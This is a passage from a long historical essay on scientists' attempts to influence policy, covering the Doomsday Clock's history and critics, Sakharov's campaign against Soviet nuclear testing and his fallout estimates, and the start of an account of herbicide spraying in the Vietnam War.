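Scientists inside the government could use the *Bulletin* to discuss policy without disclosing secrets. In July 1953, a few months before the government suspended his clearance, Oppenheimer (1953) told its readers in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* that the bomb's makers had thought it might end great wars. The editors also set limits on what they published, and had earlier declined to print speculation about the hydrogen bomb. The physicist James Cronin told Benedict that in the early 1970s the board debated whether to publish the design of an atomic bomb and decided against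 it.

### How a cover design became a warning

In 1947 the editors wanted to reach ordinary readers, and planned a magazine with a cover as striking as *Life*'s. They had little money, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017), so they turned to Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to one of the physicists, who worked without pay. She considered using a symbol for uranium, but after listening to the scientists' discussions she decided that a clock would convey their sense of urgency. She chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight, for its appearance rather than as an estimate of danger. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the Bulletin's own chronology, quotes her as saying that "it suited my eye".

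Nobody seems to have expected the clock's hand to move. In Benedict's account, the scientists thought the world would be unsafe until there was international control, so they were content with a fixed time. After the Soviet test in 1949, somebody moved the hand to three minutes to midnight, but the Bulletin no longer knows who.

Rabinowitch decided most of the Clock's early moves. A Bulletin article that TRANSCEND reposted says he constantly talked to scientists and experts in many countries, inside and outside governments, and then explained his decision in the magazine. Rachel Bronson, a later president of the Bulletin, gives the usual account in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, which is that the job passed to the Science and Security Board after he died in 1973. This does not seem quite right, because Benedict told the Bulletin's editor, Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable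 future of the Bulletin* that she restructured the board in 2008 so that one group would look after money and another would advise on content and set the Clock. Before that, a single board presumably did both.

The Science and Security Board, whose members are specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and what the Bulletin calls disruptive technologies, now sets the time every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Bronson says the members do not get the time by feeding data into a computer. They publish a statement of their reasons, which cites figures such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air but gives no weights or formula that would let an outsider calculate the time.

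Benedict also changed how the Bulletin publicized the Clock. The Bulletin had held its first press conference only in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. In January 2007 it announced a new setting simultaneously in London and Washington, with Stephen Hawking taking part. CNN carried the event live. The new setting was the first to take climate change into account.

### From seven minutes to 85 seconds

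These are the settings that matter most, with the Bulletin's main reasons:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's eye for the page |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, deep cuts in American and Soviet arsenals |
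| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear danger, climate change, online disinformation |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, and leaders' rejection of negotiation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on any of the dangers |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers, collapsing agreements |

The 1991 setting did not fit on Langsdorf's design, which showed only the last quarter of an hour. By 2020 the board wanted to signal more danger than in 1953 but had only two minutes left, so it began to count in seconds and make very small moves. When it took off a single second in 2025, it said that even this change should be read as a sign of extreme danger. A panel without a formula probably cannot tell 90 seconds from 89. The board more likely wanted to show that things had got worse without using up the time left on the clock.

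The board announced the present setting, 85 seconds to midnight, on 27 January 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) blames a failure of leadership, above all in Russia, China and the United States. It cites the fighting in Ukraine, between India and Pakistan, and over Iran's nuclear sites, and the approaching end of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It also warns about "mirror life", synthetic bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which might escape the normal controls on growth. The web page for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue still showed the Clock at 85 seconds.

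The board worries mostly about what people will do with AI. In its statement, it notes that the United States, Russia and China are all building AI into their armed forces, and that the Trump administration revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety. It fears that AI could help someone design a pathogen against which people have no defence, and that disinformation spread by AI will make every other danger harder to discuss. The accompanying section, *Disruptive technologies* (2026), gives the most detail on nuclear command. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that inform that decision. The board replies that even if a human decides, depending too heavily on a system nobody can inspect would be dangerous. It wants the three countries to discuss guidelines for military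 AI, particularly in nuclear command and control.

The section does not discuss the possibility that AI systems could escape human control. This is a little surprising, since Mecklin, who edited the statement, says the Bulletin made itself a place for people worried about superintelligence fairly early. The Bulletin has since begun a year-long AI project with money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

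### Objections to the Clock

The most common complaint about the Clock is that nobody can check its setting. The Bulletin answers that the setting isn't meant to be checked. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports the Bulletin's position that the Clock is a metaphor and a call to action. This answer is incomplete because the Bulletin also uses the Clock to compare years. A metaphor cannot support the claim that the world is closer to catastrophe than ever, which implies that 2026 is more dangerous than 1953.

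The comparison is harder still because the Clock mainly tracked the danger of nuclear war until 2007 and has covered other threats since. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), from a conservative American site, objects that "bundling every modern anxiety" into one gauge cheapens the original mission. The criticism doesn't come only from conservatives. In 2007 some of the Bulletin's own board members and the *Chicago Tribune* thought that adding climate change would dilute the message. Benedict replies, correctly, that the founders always had other technologies in mind. Rabinowitch wrote that the bomb would be only the first of many "dangerous presents from Pandora's box". The Bulletin's spokesperson tells Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that experts on all the dangers debate how to add them up and reach a judgement. But a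 nuclear war could destroy cities within an hour while climate change does its damage over decades, and a single time cannot show which of them has got worse, so readers have to go to the statement to find out.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, but the Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight. The next year it moved back to twelve. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023) remarks drily that the crisis was apparently a time of optimism compared with today. Benedict argues, in an article that Middle East Transparent reposted, that too little was known during the crisis about the standoff or how it would end, and that afterwards the two governments set up a direct telephone line and signed a test ban. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020), though hostile, concedes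 that the crisis was over too quickly for the Clock to respond, and that the Bulletin could not have known about Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against starting a war.

The defence is a good one, but it means people should not treat the Clock as an alarm. If the Clock could not register the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War, it measures slow changes such as treaties and the size of arsenals. Its moves are easier to defend as a measure of those changes, because the world was probably safer after the test ban than before the crisis.

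The last objection is that people stop listening. PJ Media compares the Clock to a smoke alarm that never stops. *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), from 404 Media, a technology news site with very different politics, makes a related point. Its writer already felt alarmed enough by the news and did not need the reminder. Benedict answers that people make fun of the Clock "but they pay attention to it, and that's the main thing".

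The Bulletin also has a financial reason to want that attention. According to Associations Now's *Organization Behind Doomsday Clock* (2018), it has relied mainly on grants and subscriptions, and its success has at times endangered its funding. Soon after Benedict arrived in 2005, she was not sure she could pay the staff, and raised about $30,000 in a week by phoning friends. She had taken the job partly because communications staff at the MacArthur Foundation, where she then worked, had "drooled over" the Clock. There is no evidence that money has ever influenced a setting, and in 1991 the Bulletin was willing to announce that the danger had fallen sharply.

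### What the public takes from it

Mecklin says the Bulletin's website has roughly 600,000 readers a month, 15 or 20 times as many as when he arrived in 2011. About half are outside the United States, and about half are under 35. He attributes much of this growth to the early decision to go digital, so the Clock cannot account for all of it. He also finds that people at parties recognise the Clock at once but not the magazine's name. The readership figures do not show whether the Bulletin changed what people believed or did.

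A survey reported 76 years after the first Clock suggests that its effect on the American public has been modest. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Most Americans don't know much about nuclear weapons* (2023), most people surveyed did not consider themselves familiar with nuclear issues, and relatively few wanted to do more about nuclear policy than vote for a candidate who shared their views. Sixty-three per cent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat effective at preventing conflict with other countries. A survey cannot show whether Americans would have known even less without the Clock.

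There is very little research on the Clock itself. In 2025 Samuel Justin Sinclair and the psychiatrist David Silbersweig published a study in the Bulletin on how the Clock's settings relate to mortality and mental health. According to Mass General Brigham, Silbersweig's hospital group, they say the Clock may capture some of the social conditions that affect health. A correlation between the Clock's settings and health could not show that the Clock had changed anybody's mind.

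Researchers could test the Clock's effect by showing it to some people and not to others, but no published study appears to have done so. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2020) used a similar approach to test messages about preparing for a nuclear attack on a diverse national sample of Americans. The Clock's effect might well differ from person to person, since an announcement that it stands at 85 seconds to midnight could move some readers to act and confirm others' view that nothing can be done. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent global dangers or ignore them.

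### Whether officials respond

The Clock might influence officials by persuading them directly or by worrying the people who elect them. The 2026 statement tries both, urging national leaders to find a way back and citizens to insist that they do. No study seems to have measured either effect. The Clock's past settings can't show whether it influenced governments, because the Bulletin moves the hands after governments have acted. The Clock would have moved back after treaties even if it had no effect on the negotiators.

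The board is pessimistic about its influence on leaders. Its chair, Daniel Holz, told reporters in January 2026 that "rather than heed this warning", major countries had become more aggressive (Rogers, 2026, *Doomsday Clock 2026*). One bad year is weak evidence that the warnings fail, since governments might have behaved worse without them. But the board has less bargaining power than the scientists of 1945 did. Rabinowitch and Goldsmith spoke for people who had built the bomb and whom the government still wanted to employ. Today's board consists largely of experts who study the dangers from outside government, which can ignore them without putting its weapons or laboratories at risk.

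The Bulletin's best example of public pressure is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. In its chronology, the Bulletin credits Reagan and Gorbachev with achieving the treaty but says that public opposition in Western Europe inspired it. This is plausible, though the protesters failed to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in 1983. The protesters also had electoral influence, which the Clock lacks, because they lived and voted in the countries where the missiles were to be based.

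## Sakharov and the campaign to stop nuclear tests

Andrei Sakharov could telephone the leader of the Soviet Union, but hardly anyone outside the weapons programme knew who he was until he was in his late forties. Between 1958 and 1963 he tried four times to stop or limit Soviet nuclear tests. The first three attempts failed, but within months of the fourth, the government did what he had proposed.

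### What the state gave him

In June 1948 the Soviet government put Sakharov, then a junior researcher in Moscow, into a secret group to design a hydrogen bomb. He had turned down weapons work twice before, but this time, he recalled, nobody asked for his consent. By August he had proposed a design that the physicists called the "layer cake". In 1950 he moved to Sarov, a closed town behind barbed wire that its scientists called the Installation. Convicts had built it, and until 1953 he could watch them march past his windows, followed by guard dogs. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, an online biography from sakharov.space that relies heavily on his memoirs, describes his life in the programme.

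The layer cake exploded on 12 August 1953 with a force of 400 kilotons. The Academy of Sciences elected Sakharov a full member at 32, and the government gave him a large cash prize, a car and a country house. It also tolerated behaviour that would have ruined other people, because he was too valuable to the programme to punish. In 1948 he had told a KGB general that he would not join the Communist Party because he condemned its mass arrests of innocent people.

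Sakharov could not decide how the state used his work. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a more powerful two-stage bomb, and the blast killed a soldier and a small girl many kilometres away. At dinner that evening Sakharov proposed a toast to future bombs exploding just as well, but never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, replied with an obscene joke implying that the scientists should make the weapons and leave others to aim them. Sakharov wrote that he had already known this, but the joke "completely altered" his thinking.

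### The victims of one megaton

Sakharov's first public objection to testing began with a government request. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, asked him to write about the dangers of fallout. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* dates the request to 1957 and says Kurchatov wanted a reply to American claims about a "clean" bomb; the online biography dates it to the spring of 1958. Edward Teller had told President Eisenhower that more tests would lead to weapons powered almost entirely by fusion, which would leave few of the radioactive fragments that fission produces. But in December 1957 the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that fusion also releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. This radioactive form of carbon has a half-life of about 5,700 years and gets into all living things.

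Sakharov worked out how many people radioactive carbon from nuclear tests would harm. His paper appeared in the Soviet journal *Atomic Energy* in June 1958, and an English version is available as Sakharov (1990), *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*. He assumed that radiation has no safe threshold and that the risk is proportional to the dose. For inherited disease, he had a physical reason to assume this, since a single ionisation can alter a gene. If this assumption is right, the total harm depends only on the total dose, however many people or generations share it.

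For a bomb of one megaton (a million tons of TNT), the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Sakharov's figure |
|---|---|
| Neutrons released, nearly all of which make carbon-14 | 2.25 × 10²⁶ |
| Decays per gram of carbon for each carbon-14 atom made | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Decays per gram of carbon, over all future time | 4.5 million |
| Resulting dose to human tissue, which is about 18% carbon | 0.00075 roentgen |
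| People alive at any one time over the next few thousand years | 30 billion |
| Cases of serious harm per person per roentgen | 0.0003 |
| Victims | About 6,600 |

Sakharov found a clever way to calculate the second figure without knowing in detail how carbon moves between air, sea and living things. Cosmic rays constantly make carbon-14, which naturally decays as fast as they make it. He could therefore divide the measured rate of decay in a gram of natural carbon by the rate at which cosmic rays make new atoms over the whole earth.

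The estimate of risk per roentgen was much rougher. About 2 per cent of births involved hereditary disease, and geneticists attributed about 5 per cent of the mutations behind it to natural radiation. A person receives about ten roentgens from natural sources in a lifetime, so each roentgen causes about one case in 10,000 people. Sakharov tripled this figure to allow for cancer, weaker immunity and early ageing. His separate estimates for these three effects added up to six times the genetic effect, but he used the lower number.

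Someone who lives for sixty years would receive only about six millionths of a roentgen from the bomb's carbon-14, and would have less than two chances in a billion of being one of its victims. But on Sakharov's assumptions, about four trillion people would live during the 8,000 years over which he calculated the harm, so the bomb would have several thousand victims in total.

Sakharov estimated a total of about 10,000 victims per megaton, including those harmed by radioactive strontium and caesium, which do their damage within a generation or two. He estimated that all the tests up to then amounted to 50 megatons, which meant half a million victims. People often quote these figures as deaths, but they also include non-fatal hereditary diseases.

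Sakharov also answered the usual defences of testing. Some writers pointed out that cosmic rays gave people a larger dose than the tests did. He replied that the two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's deaths, which did not make war normal. Others compared fallout to car accidents. Sakharov wrote that cars improve people's lives and careless drivers can be prosecuted, whereas nobody could prove that a particular death came from a test. He added that future generations could not defend themselves.

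### How the estimate has held up

The physicist Frank von Hippel checked Sakharov's figures in 1990, in an appendix to the English version. He found that the total dose was about four times too high, mainly because Sakharov assumed a population of 30 billion, while United Nations projections suggested about 10 billion. The risk per unit of dose was about six times too low. These errors nearly cancel, so Sakharov's estimate of about 10,000 victims per megaton was close to what a scientist would have calculated in 1990.

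von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, repeated the exercise for every atmospheric test from 1945 to 1980, about 440 megatons in all. Scaling up Sakharov's carbon-14 estimate gives 3 million serious illnesses over thousands of years. Risk figures that the US National Academies published in 2006 give between 1.3 and 5.2 million, and about half of the cancers would be fatal. Sakharov had also understated the amount of testing, since the real total by the end of 1957 was about 95 megatons.

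The two calculations agree partly by luck, and both depend most on the same assumption, that risk falls in proportion to dose even at very small doses. Nobody can observe the effect of a millionth of a roentgen. Any extra cancers from the tests will be undetectable among the far larger number from other causes, and researchers have not found inherited damage even in the families of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. If very small doses do no harm, most of the victims Sakharov predicted do not exist. The National Academies still assume proportional risk, so his method remains standard.

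### The American campaign

Western readers paid no attention to Sakharov's paper, although the US government was having the journal translated. They were already hearing much the same from Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate. Pauling had organised a petition for an international agreement to stop tests, which more than 9,000 scientists had signed when he took it to the United Nations in January 1958. The number later passed 11,000, compared with 70 for Szilárd's petition of 1945. Few of the signers worked on weapons, so their governments did not depend on them, but unlike Szilárd they could publish their petition.

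A few months after Sakharov's paper came out, Pauling estimated in the journal *Science* that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects. That is about 1,800 per megaton, close to Sakharov's figure of 2,200 cases of hereditary disease. The public worried more about strontium-90, which collects in bones and teeth. Researchers in St. Louis gathered baby teeth to measure it. Strontium-90 was easy to detect because it does not occur naturally, whereas the tests raised the natural level of carbon-14 by only about 2 per cent.

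Teller was the best-known opponent of a ban. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), he and Albert Latter calculated that fallout shortened the average life by about two days, and that smoking a pack of cigarettes a day did a thousand times more damage. These figures do not really contradict Sakharov and Pauling, because a very small average loss across billions of people can still mean many victims. The dispute was about whether a government may impose such a risk in return for better weapons. Teller's comparison is weak on that point, since smokers choose to smoke.

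Teller had persuaded Eisenhower to oppose a ban. But after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Eisenhower gave more standing to the President's Science Advisory Committee, whose members included Rabi and Bethe. According to the National Security Archive, the committee developed arguments for limiting tests and studied whether anyone could verify a ban. This question became urgent on 31 March 1958, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned him that if American tests continued, the "slight military gains" would be "outweighed by the political losses", according to OpEdNews.

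Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to let a conference of experts study how to detect nuclear tests. According to the encyclopaedia article *Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Americans wanted 650 monitoring posts when the conference met in Geneva that summer, the Soviet side wanted 100 to 110, and the British worked out a compromise. On 21 August the experts announced that a control system was technically feasible. They thought it could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more, and explosions in the air down to one kiloton.

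Eisenhower agreed that month to join a moratorium and open talks on a treaty. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) records that all three countries rushed to finish their planned tests first. They stopped testing from November. Pressure from Khrushchev and the public had given Eisenhower a political reason to want a moratorium, so his advisers did not create it. But opponents had argued that nobody could police a ban, and the scientists gave him an answer to that technical objection, which he could not have judged himself.

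### Kurchatov's flight to the Crimea

The Soviet halt to testing had begun before Sakharov's articles appeared, so they cannot have caused it. The articles were useful as propaganda. Khrushchev personally approved a popular version, which the government printed in several languages in a magazine for foreigners and kept from Soviet readers.

When the Americans and British kept testing, Khrushchev ordered Soviet laboratories to prepare to resume their own tests. Sakharov thought such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet Union. In September 1958 he took a list of proposals to Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of changing Khrushchev's mind. Slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduce the page of Sakharov's memoirs that describes this.

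Sakharov wanted the Soviet Union to hold off testing for a year from Khrushchev's announcement, because the Americans and British had said they needed only a year. Meanwhile, the laboratories would redesign their new bombs so that the armed forces could adopt them untested, and invest in computers and laboratory experiments to replace explosions. The slides present this as an early version of the methods the United States later used to maintain its weapons without testing them. He was trying to make restraint easier for the state, and he worked out how in more practical detail than Szilárd or the General Advisory Committee had.

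Kurchatov agreed with Sakharov and flew to Yalta, where Khrushchev was on holiday, but Khrushchev rejected the plan. Sakharov said he did not know the details of what happened there. He had only heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and no longer trusted Kurchatov, who died about a year and a half later.

Soviet tests resumed on 30 September and stopped again in early November. Since the moratorium came anyway, the Soviet Union would have given up about five weeks of testing by accepting the plan, but Sakharov himself called the tests a great success and technically important.

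### "A jellyfish"

The three countries kept to the moratorium for almost three years, though France began testing in 1960. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that Soviet tests would resume that autumn. Khrushchev had not invited discussion, but Sakharov passed him a note. In it, Sakharov argued that new tests would mainly help the United States improve its weapons, and asked whether they would not do irreparable harm to the test-ban talks and to disarmament.

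Khrushchev answered at the dinner that followed, speaking in front of everyone for half an hour or more. He said that Sakharov had moved beyond science into politics, where he did not belong, and that scientists should make and test their bombs and leave politics to the specialists. He said he would be "a jellyfish", and not the head of the government, if he listened to people like Sakharov.

Those words come from Sakharov's memoirs. Khrushchev, however, claimed in his own memoirs that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume testing. Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, thinks the real cause was the crisis over Berlin, along with Khrushchev's wish to look tough to the new American president, John F. Kennedy. Both memoirs may be right about the scientists, since the American Institute of Physics says that Sakharov was the only one who objected openly, and Sakharov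 wrote that his colleagues did not share his views on testing.

Sakharov's memoirs are not always reliable. In them he describes thinking up a giant nuclear torpedo to destroy ports, and feeling ashamed when the idea disgusted an admiral. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* points out that no other source has this story, and that Stalin had endorsed such a torpedo in 1952. But the doubtful story makes Sakharov look worse, so he can't have been writing simply to flatter himself.

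### The largest bomb ever tested

After the rebuke, Sakharov returned to work and managed the project that produced the bomb now known as the Tsar Bomba. His team designed and built the 100-megaton weapon in about four months. He later wrote that he had been thinking about such a device before anyone formally asked for it. He wanted it to set an absolute record, so that the government would have no reason to order another series of atmospheric tests.

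He also made the test smaller. In most hydrogen bombs, neutrons from fusion split a surrounding layer of ordinary uranium, and this fission supplies at least half of the energy and most of the fallout. Sakharov had the uranium replaced with lead. On 30 October 1961 the bomb exploded over the Arctic with a force of about 50 megatons, only about 3 per cent of it from fission. Wellerstein calls it one of the cleanest nuclear weapons ever tested, relative to its size. At full strength, with the uranium, it would have released about half as much fission debris as all the tests before the moratorium combined.

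Carbon-14 depends on the total energy, whether it comes from fission or fusion, so halving the yield halved that too. By Sakharov's own estimate, the change spared about 330,000 future victims. In July he had been only an adviser, but here he had authority over the design and could act on his conscience without persuading Khrushchev. (Khrushchev told a party congress that the full bomb might break the Soviet Union's own windows, so he may have had his own reasons to accept the smaller one.)

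By the same estimate, the bomb that did explode, which Sakharov had helped make so large, will harm another 330,000 people. The state gave him his third Hero of Socialist Labour medal. The London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work* describes him as two men, the first a "cold-blooded inventor" blindly absorbed in his weapons. That description is too simple, because Sakharov had been counting the victims since 1958, though this did not stop him from building the bomb.

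### Two nearly identical tests

Sakharov had hoped that this test series would be the last, but he was disappointed within a year. By the autumn of 1962 his laboratory and its rival at Chelyabinsk had independently designed similar warheads of the same calculated power, and each wanted to test its own. Sakharov thought that testing both would needlessly double the number of victims. He asked Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, to cancel one of the tests, without success. He then offered the head of the rival laboratory a deal in which his own laboratory would give up its test.

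The rival device exploded on 25 September. It had the expected power but was somewhat heavier than Sakharov's, and officials scheduled the second test anyway. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, without success. Slavsky secretly made the explosion several hours earlier so that Sakharov could not interfere, and it took place on 27 September. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He said the most terrible lesson of his life was that "you can't sit on two chairs at once".

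The account of these efforts comes mostly from Sakharov himself. It is a little hard on the officials, because the second test did show that the lighter of the two warheads worked. But this was a much smaller request than his earlier ones. He was giving a technical opinion, against his own laboratory's interest, rather than questioning Soviet foreign policy, where Khrushchev could claim to know better, and the minister still preferred to go ahead.

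### A ban with an exception

Talks on a complete ban had meanwhile stalled over how to check for underground tests, because a distant seismometer could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In December 1962 Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections but would allow only two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States wanted up to five, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

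In the spring of 1963 Viktor Adamskii, a physicist who worked under Sakharov, suggested a treaty that would ban tests in the air, under water and in space but leave out underground explosions. Other countries could detect the banned tests without sending inspectors, and those tests produced almost all the fallout. Adamskii wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly proposed such a ban. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opened talks in Moscow on 15 July and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

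Sakharov was proud of his part in this, and there is some support for it outside his memoirs. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Adamskii describes how he and his colleagues, worried about fallout, tried to win over Soviet policy-makers. His account confirms that they tried, but it is harder to show that they succeeded. The American Institute of Physics says that Sakharov convinced the leaders, and von Hippel says that this time they listened, but von Hippel's source is the memoirs.

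The idea was not new, either. Eisenhower had proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev had turned him down. According to ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomats, the Western governments had long favoured a treaty that still allowed underground tests as an alternative to a complete ban. Khrushchev would have known this option was available without Adamskii's memorandum. The memorandum may still have helped, because it came from the people who would have to design Soviet weapons under the treaty and showed that they could accept its limits.

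### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most common explanation. It frightened both leaders, and each then wanted an agreement to ease tension. Weil (2011), in *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis comparing several explanations of Khrushchev's behaviour, concludes that leaders are most likely to rethink their beliefs after such an event. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of the anti-nuclear group SANE, offered to act as a go-between when he met Kennedy in November 1962.

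Both countries had also just tested heavily, setting off 176 explosions in 1961 and 1962 with a combined force of 264 megatons, more than half the energy of all atmospheric tests in history. They therefore had less to lose by pausing atmospheric tests than they would have had in 1960, and they could continue testing underground. Relations between the Soviet Union and China were getting worse too, so Khrushchev had less reason to defer to Chinese objections.

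The crisis can explain why the two sides wanted a treaty in 1963, but not why they chose one on nuclear tests rather than on missiles or Berlin. They had a draft on tests at hand because people around the world had been protesting about fallout since the mid-1950s, and scientists had given the protesters most of their evidence. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argues that scientists' movements across national borders influenced even the Soviet government, and *Unarmed Forces*, a review of his book in Physics Today, finds the argument powerful. The public campaign probably mattered more than anything Sakharov did in private. There would very likely still have been a treaty without him, perhaps some months later, but it is much less clear that the governments would have spent five years negotiating about tests at all without the fallout studies and the protests.

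### What the treaty left out

The treaty nearly ended fallout from testing. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but together they added only about 31 megatons. Sakharov thought the agreement had saved hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions. His assumptions support that estimate, since they imply more than a million victims for each additional year of testing at the rate of 1961 and 1962. The treaty also made it harder to develop weapons that needed large tests. Wellerstein writes that in early 1963 the Pentagon had formally asked for the most powerful bomb a B-52 could carry.

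The 1963 treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The nuclear powers conducted more than a thousand underground tests after it was signed, and used them to develop new warheads. Exempting underground tests had removed the dispute over inspections, but it also removed the campaign's best argument. People who had marched because of strontium in their children's teeth had less reason to object to an explosion in a sealed shaft in Nevada, and Sakharov stopped worrying about the biological effects of testing.

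### From adviser to exile

Sakharov stayed at the Installation after the treaty, partly because he believed that his presence might be decisive in a future crisis. Then he began to speak on matters outside his field. In 1966 he joined a silent demonstration for human rights in Moscow, and in 1967 he wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, in defence of imprisoned dissidents. That summer he also asked permission to publish an article on the dangers of missile defence, but the authorities refused.

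In 1968, instead of appealing to the leadership again, Sakharov wrote a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom*, which warned of nuclear war and argued that lasting peace required free debate inside the Soviet Union. He gave it to the historian Roy Medvedev to circulate in typed copies, and accepted that some might reach the West. Time's *Sakharov*, an extract from his memoirs, describes how the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, sent the Installation's scientific director to ask him to withdraw it. Sakharov said it was too late. On 10 July, seven years to the day after his clash with Khrushchev, he heard on a foreign radio station that a Dutch newspaper had printed the essay. He left the Installation the next day and never entered his office again.

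Sources other than the memoirs support this part of the story well. *The New York Times* published the essay on 22 July, and the Stalin Digital Archive lists KGB reports to the party leadership on how to respond to it and on Sakharov's last visit to the Installation. The essay gave him a worldwide audience, which ten years of private advice had not, but he immediately lost his access to secret work because of it. By then he could accept that loss more easily, because his private advice was no longer having any effect.

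Sakharov became the best-known defender of human rights in the Soviet Union and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government banished him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. A 1981 piece in Physics Today compared this with Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance. The comparison understates how harshly the Soviet government treated Sakharov. Police stood guard outside his flat, whereas Oppenheimer kept his job at Princeton and could travel and speak as he liked.

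Sakharov returned to Moscow on 23 December 1986, according to Lubkin, the editor of *Physics Today*. The Soviet Union was then observing another unilateral moratorium on underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had left legal. Mikhail Gorbachev had begun the moratorium in August 1985 and, as *Physics Today*'s *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts, extended it through 1986. This time the United States did not join.

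## The campaign against herbicides in the Vietnam War

In the 1960s American biologists campaigned against a weapon that their own field had produced, as physicists had done with nuclear weapons. From 1962 to 1971, the US Air Force sprayed South Vietnam with herbicides in Operation Ranch Hand. President Lyndon Johnson ignored the scientists who protested. Under Richard Nixon the military stopped using Agent Orange, the best known of the herbicides, and then phased out the rest. In 1975 Gerald Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war.

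### How plant hormones became a weapon

In the early twentieth century biologists found that a hormone makes seedlings bend towards light, and they later found that large doses of it kill plants. In late 1941 Ezra Kraus, who chaired the botany department at the University of Chicago, proposed using such chemicals to destroy Japan's rice and strip the forests that hid its military depots. From 1944 the Army's biological warfare centre at Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick) in Maryland tested about a thousand substances. Two of the most effective, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, make broad-leaved plants grow wildly until their leaves shrivel and drop. The United States never used them against Japan, and after the war farmers adopted them as weedkillers.

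President Kennedy approved limited herbicide spraying in Vietnam in November 1961. The military wanted to remove forest that hid communist guerrillas, and to clear the ground around bases, roads and canals. It also sprayed crops to deprive the guerrillas of food. Each mixture got its nickname from the coloured band on its barrels.

| Agent | Main ingredients | Years | Million litres sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|
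| Purple | 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T | 1962–65 | 1.9 |
| Orange | 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T | 1965–70 | 45.7 |
| White | 2,4-D and picloram | 1966–71 | 20.6 |
| Blue | Cacodylic acid, an arsenic compound used mainly on crops | 1962–71 | 4.7 |

*The extent and patterns of usage of Agent Orange and other herbicides* (Stellman, Stellman and colleagues, 2003) corrected the military's flight records and found some 200 missions that earlier counts had missed. By its count, aircraft sprayed about 73 million litres of herbicide over roughly 26,000 square kilometres, or 15 per cent of South Vietnam, and sprayed most of that area more than once.

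Making 2,4,5-T can also produce a dioxin called TCDD, which is extremely poisonous. The amount varied from one manufacturer and batch to another, so nobody knows how much reached Vietnam. Stellman and colleagues estimated that it was more than 360 kilograms, at least twice the official estimate of 1974. Their figure assumes that Agent Orange contained 3 parts of dioxin per million, but they thought 13 might be more realistic. They also estimated that between 2.1 and 4.8 million people were living in hamlets that aircraft sprayed directly.

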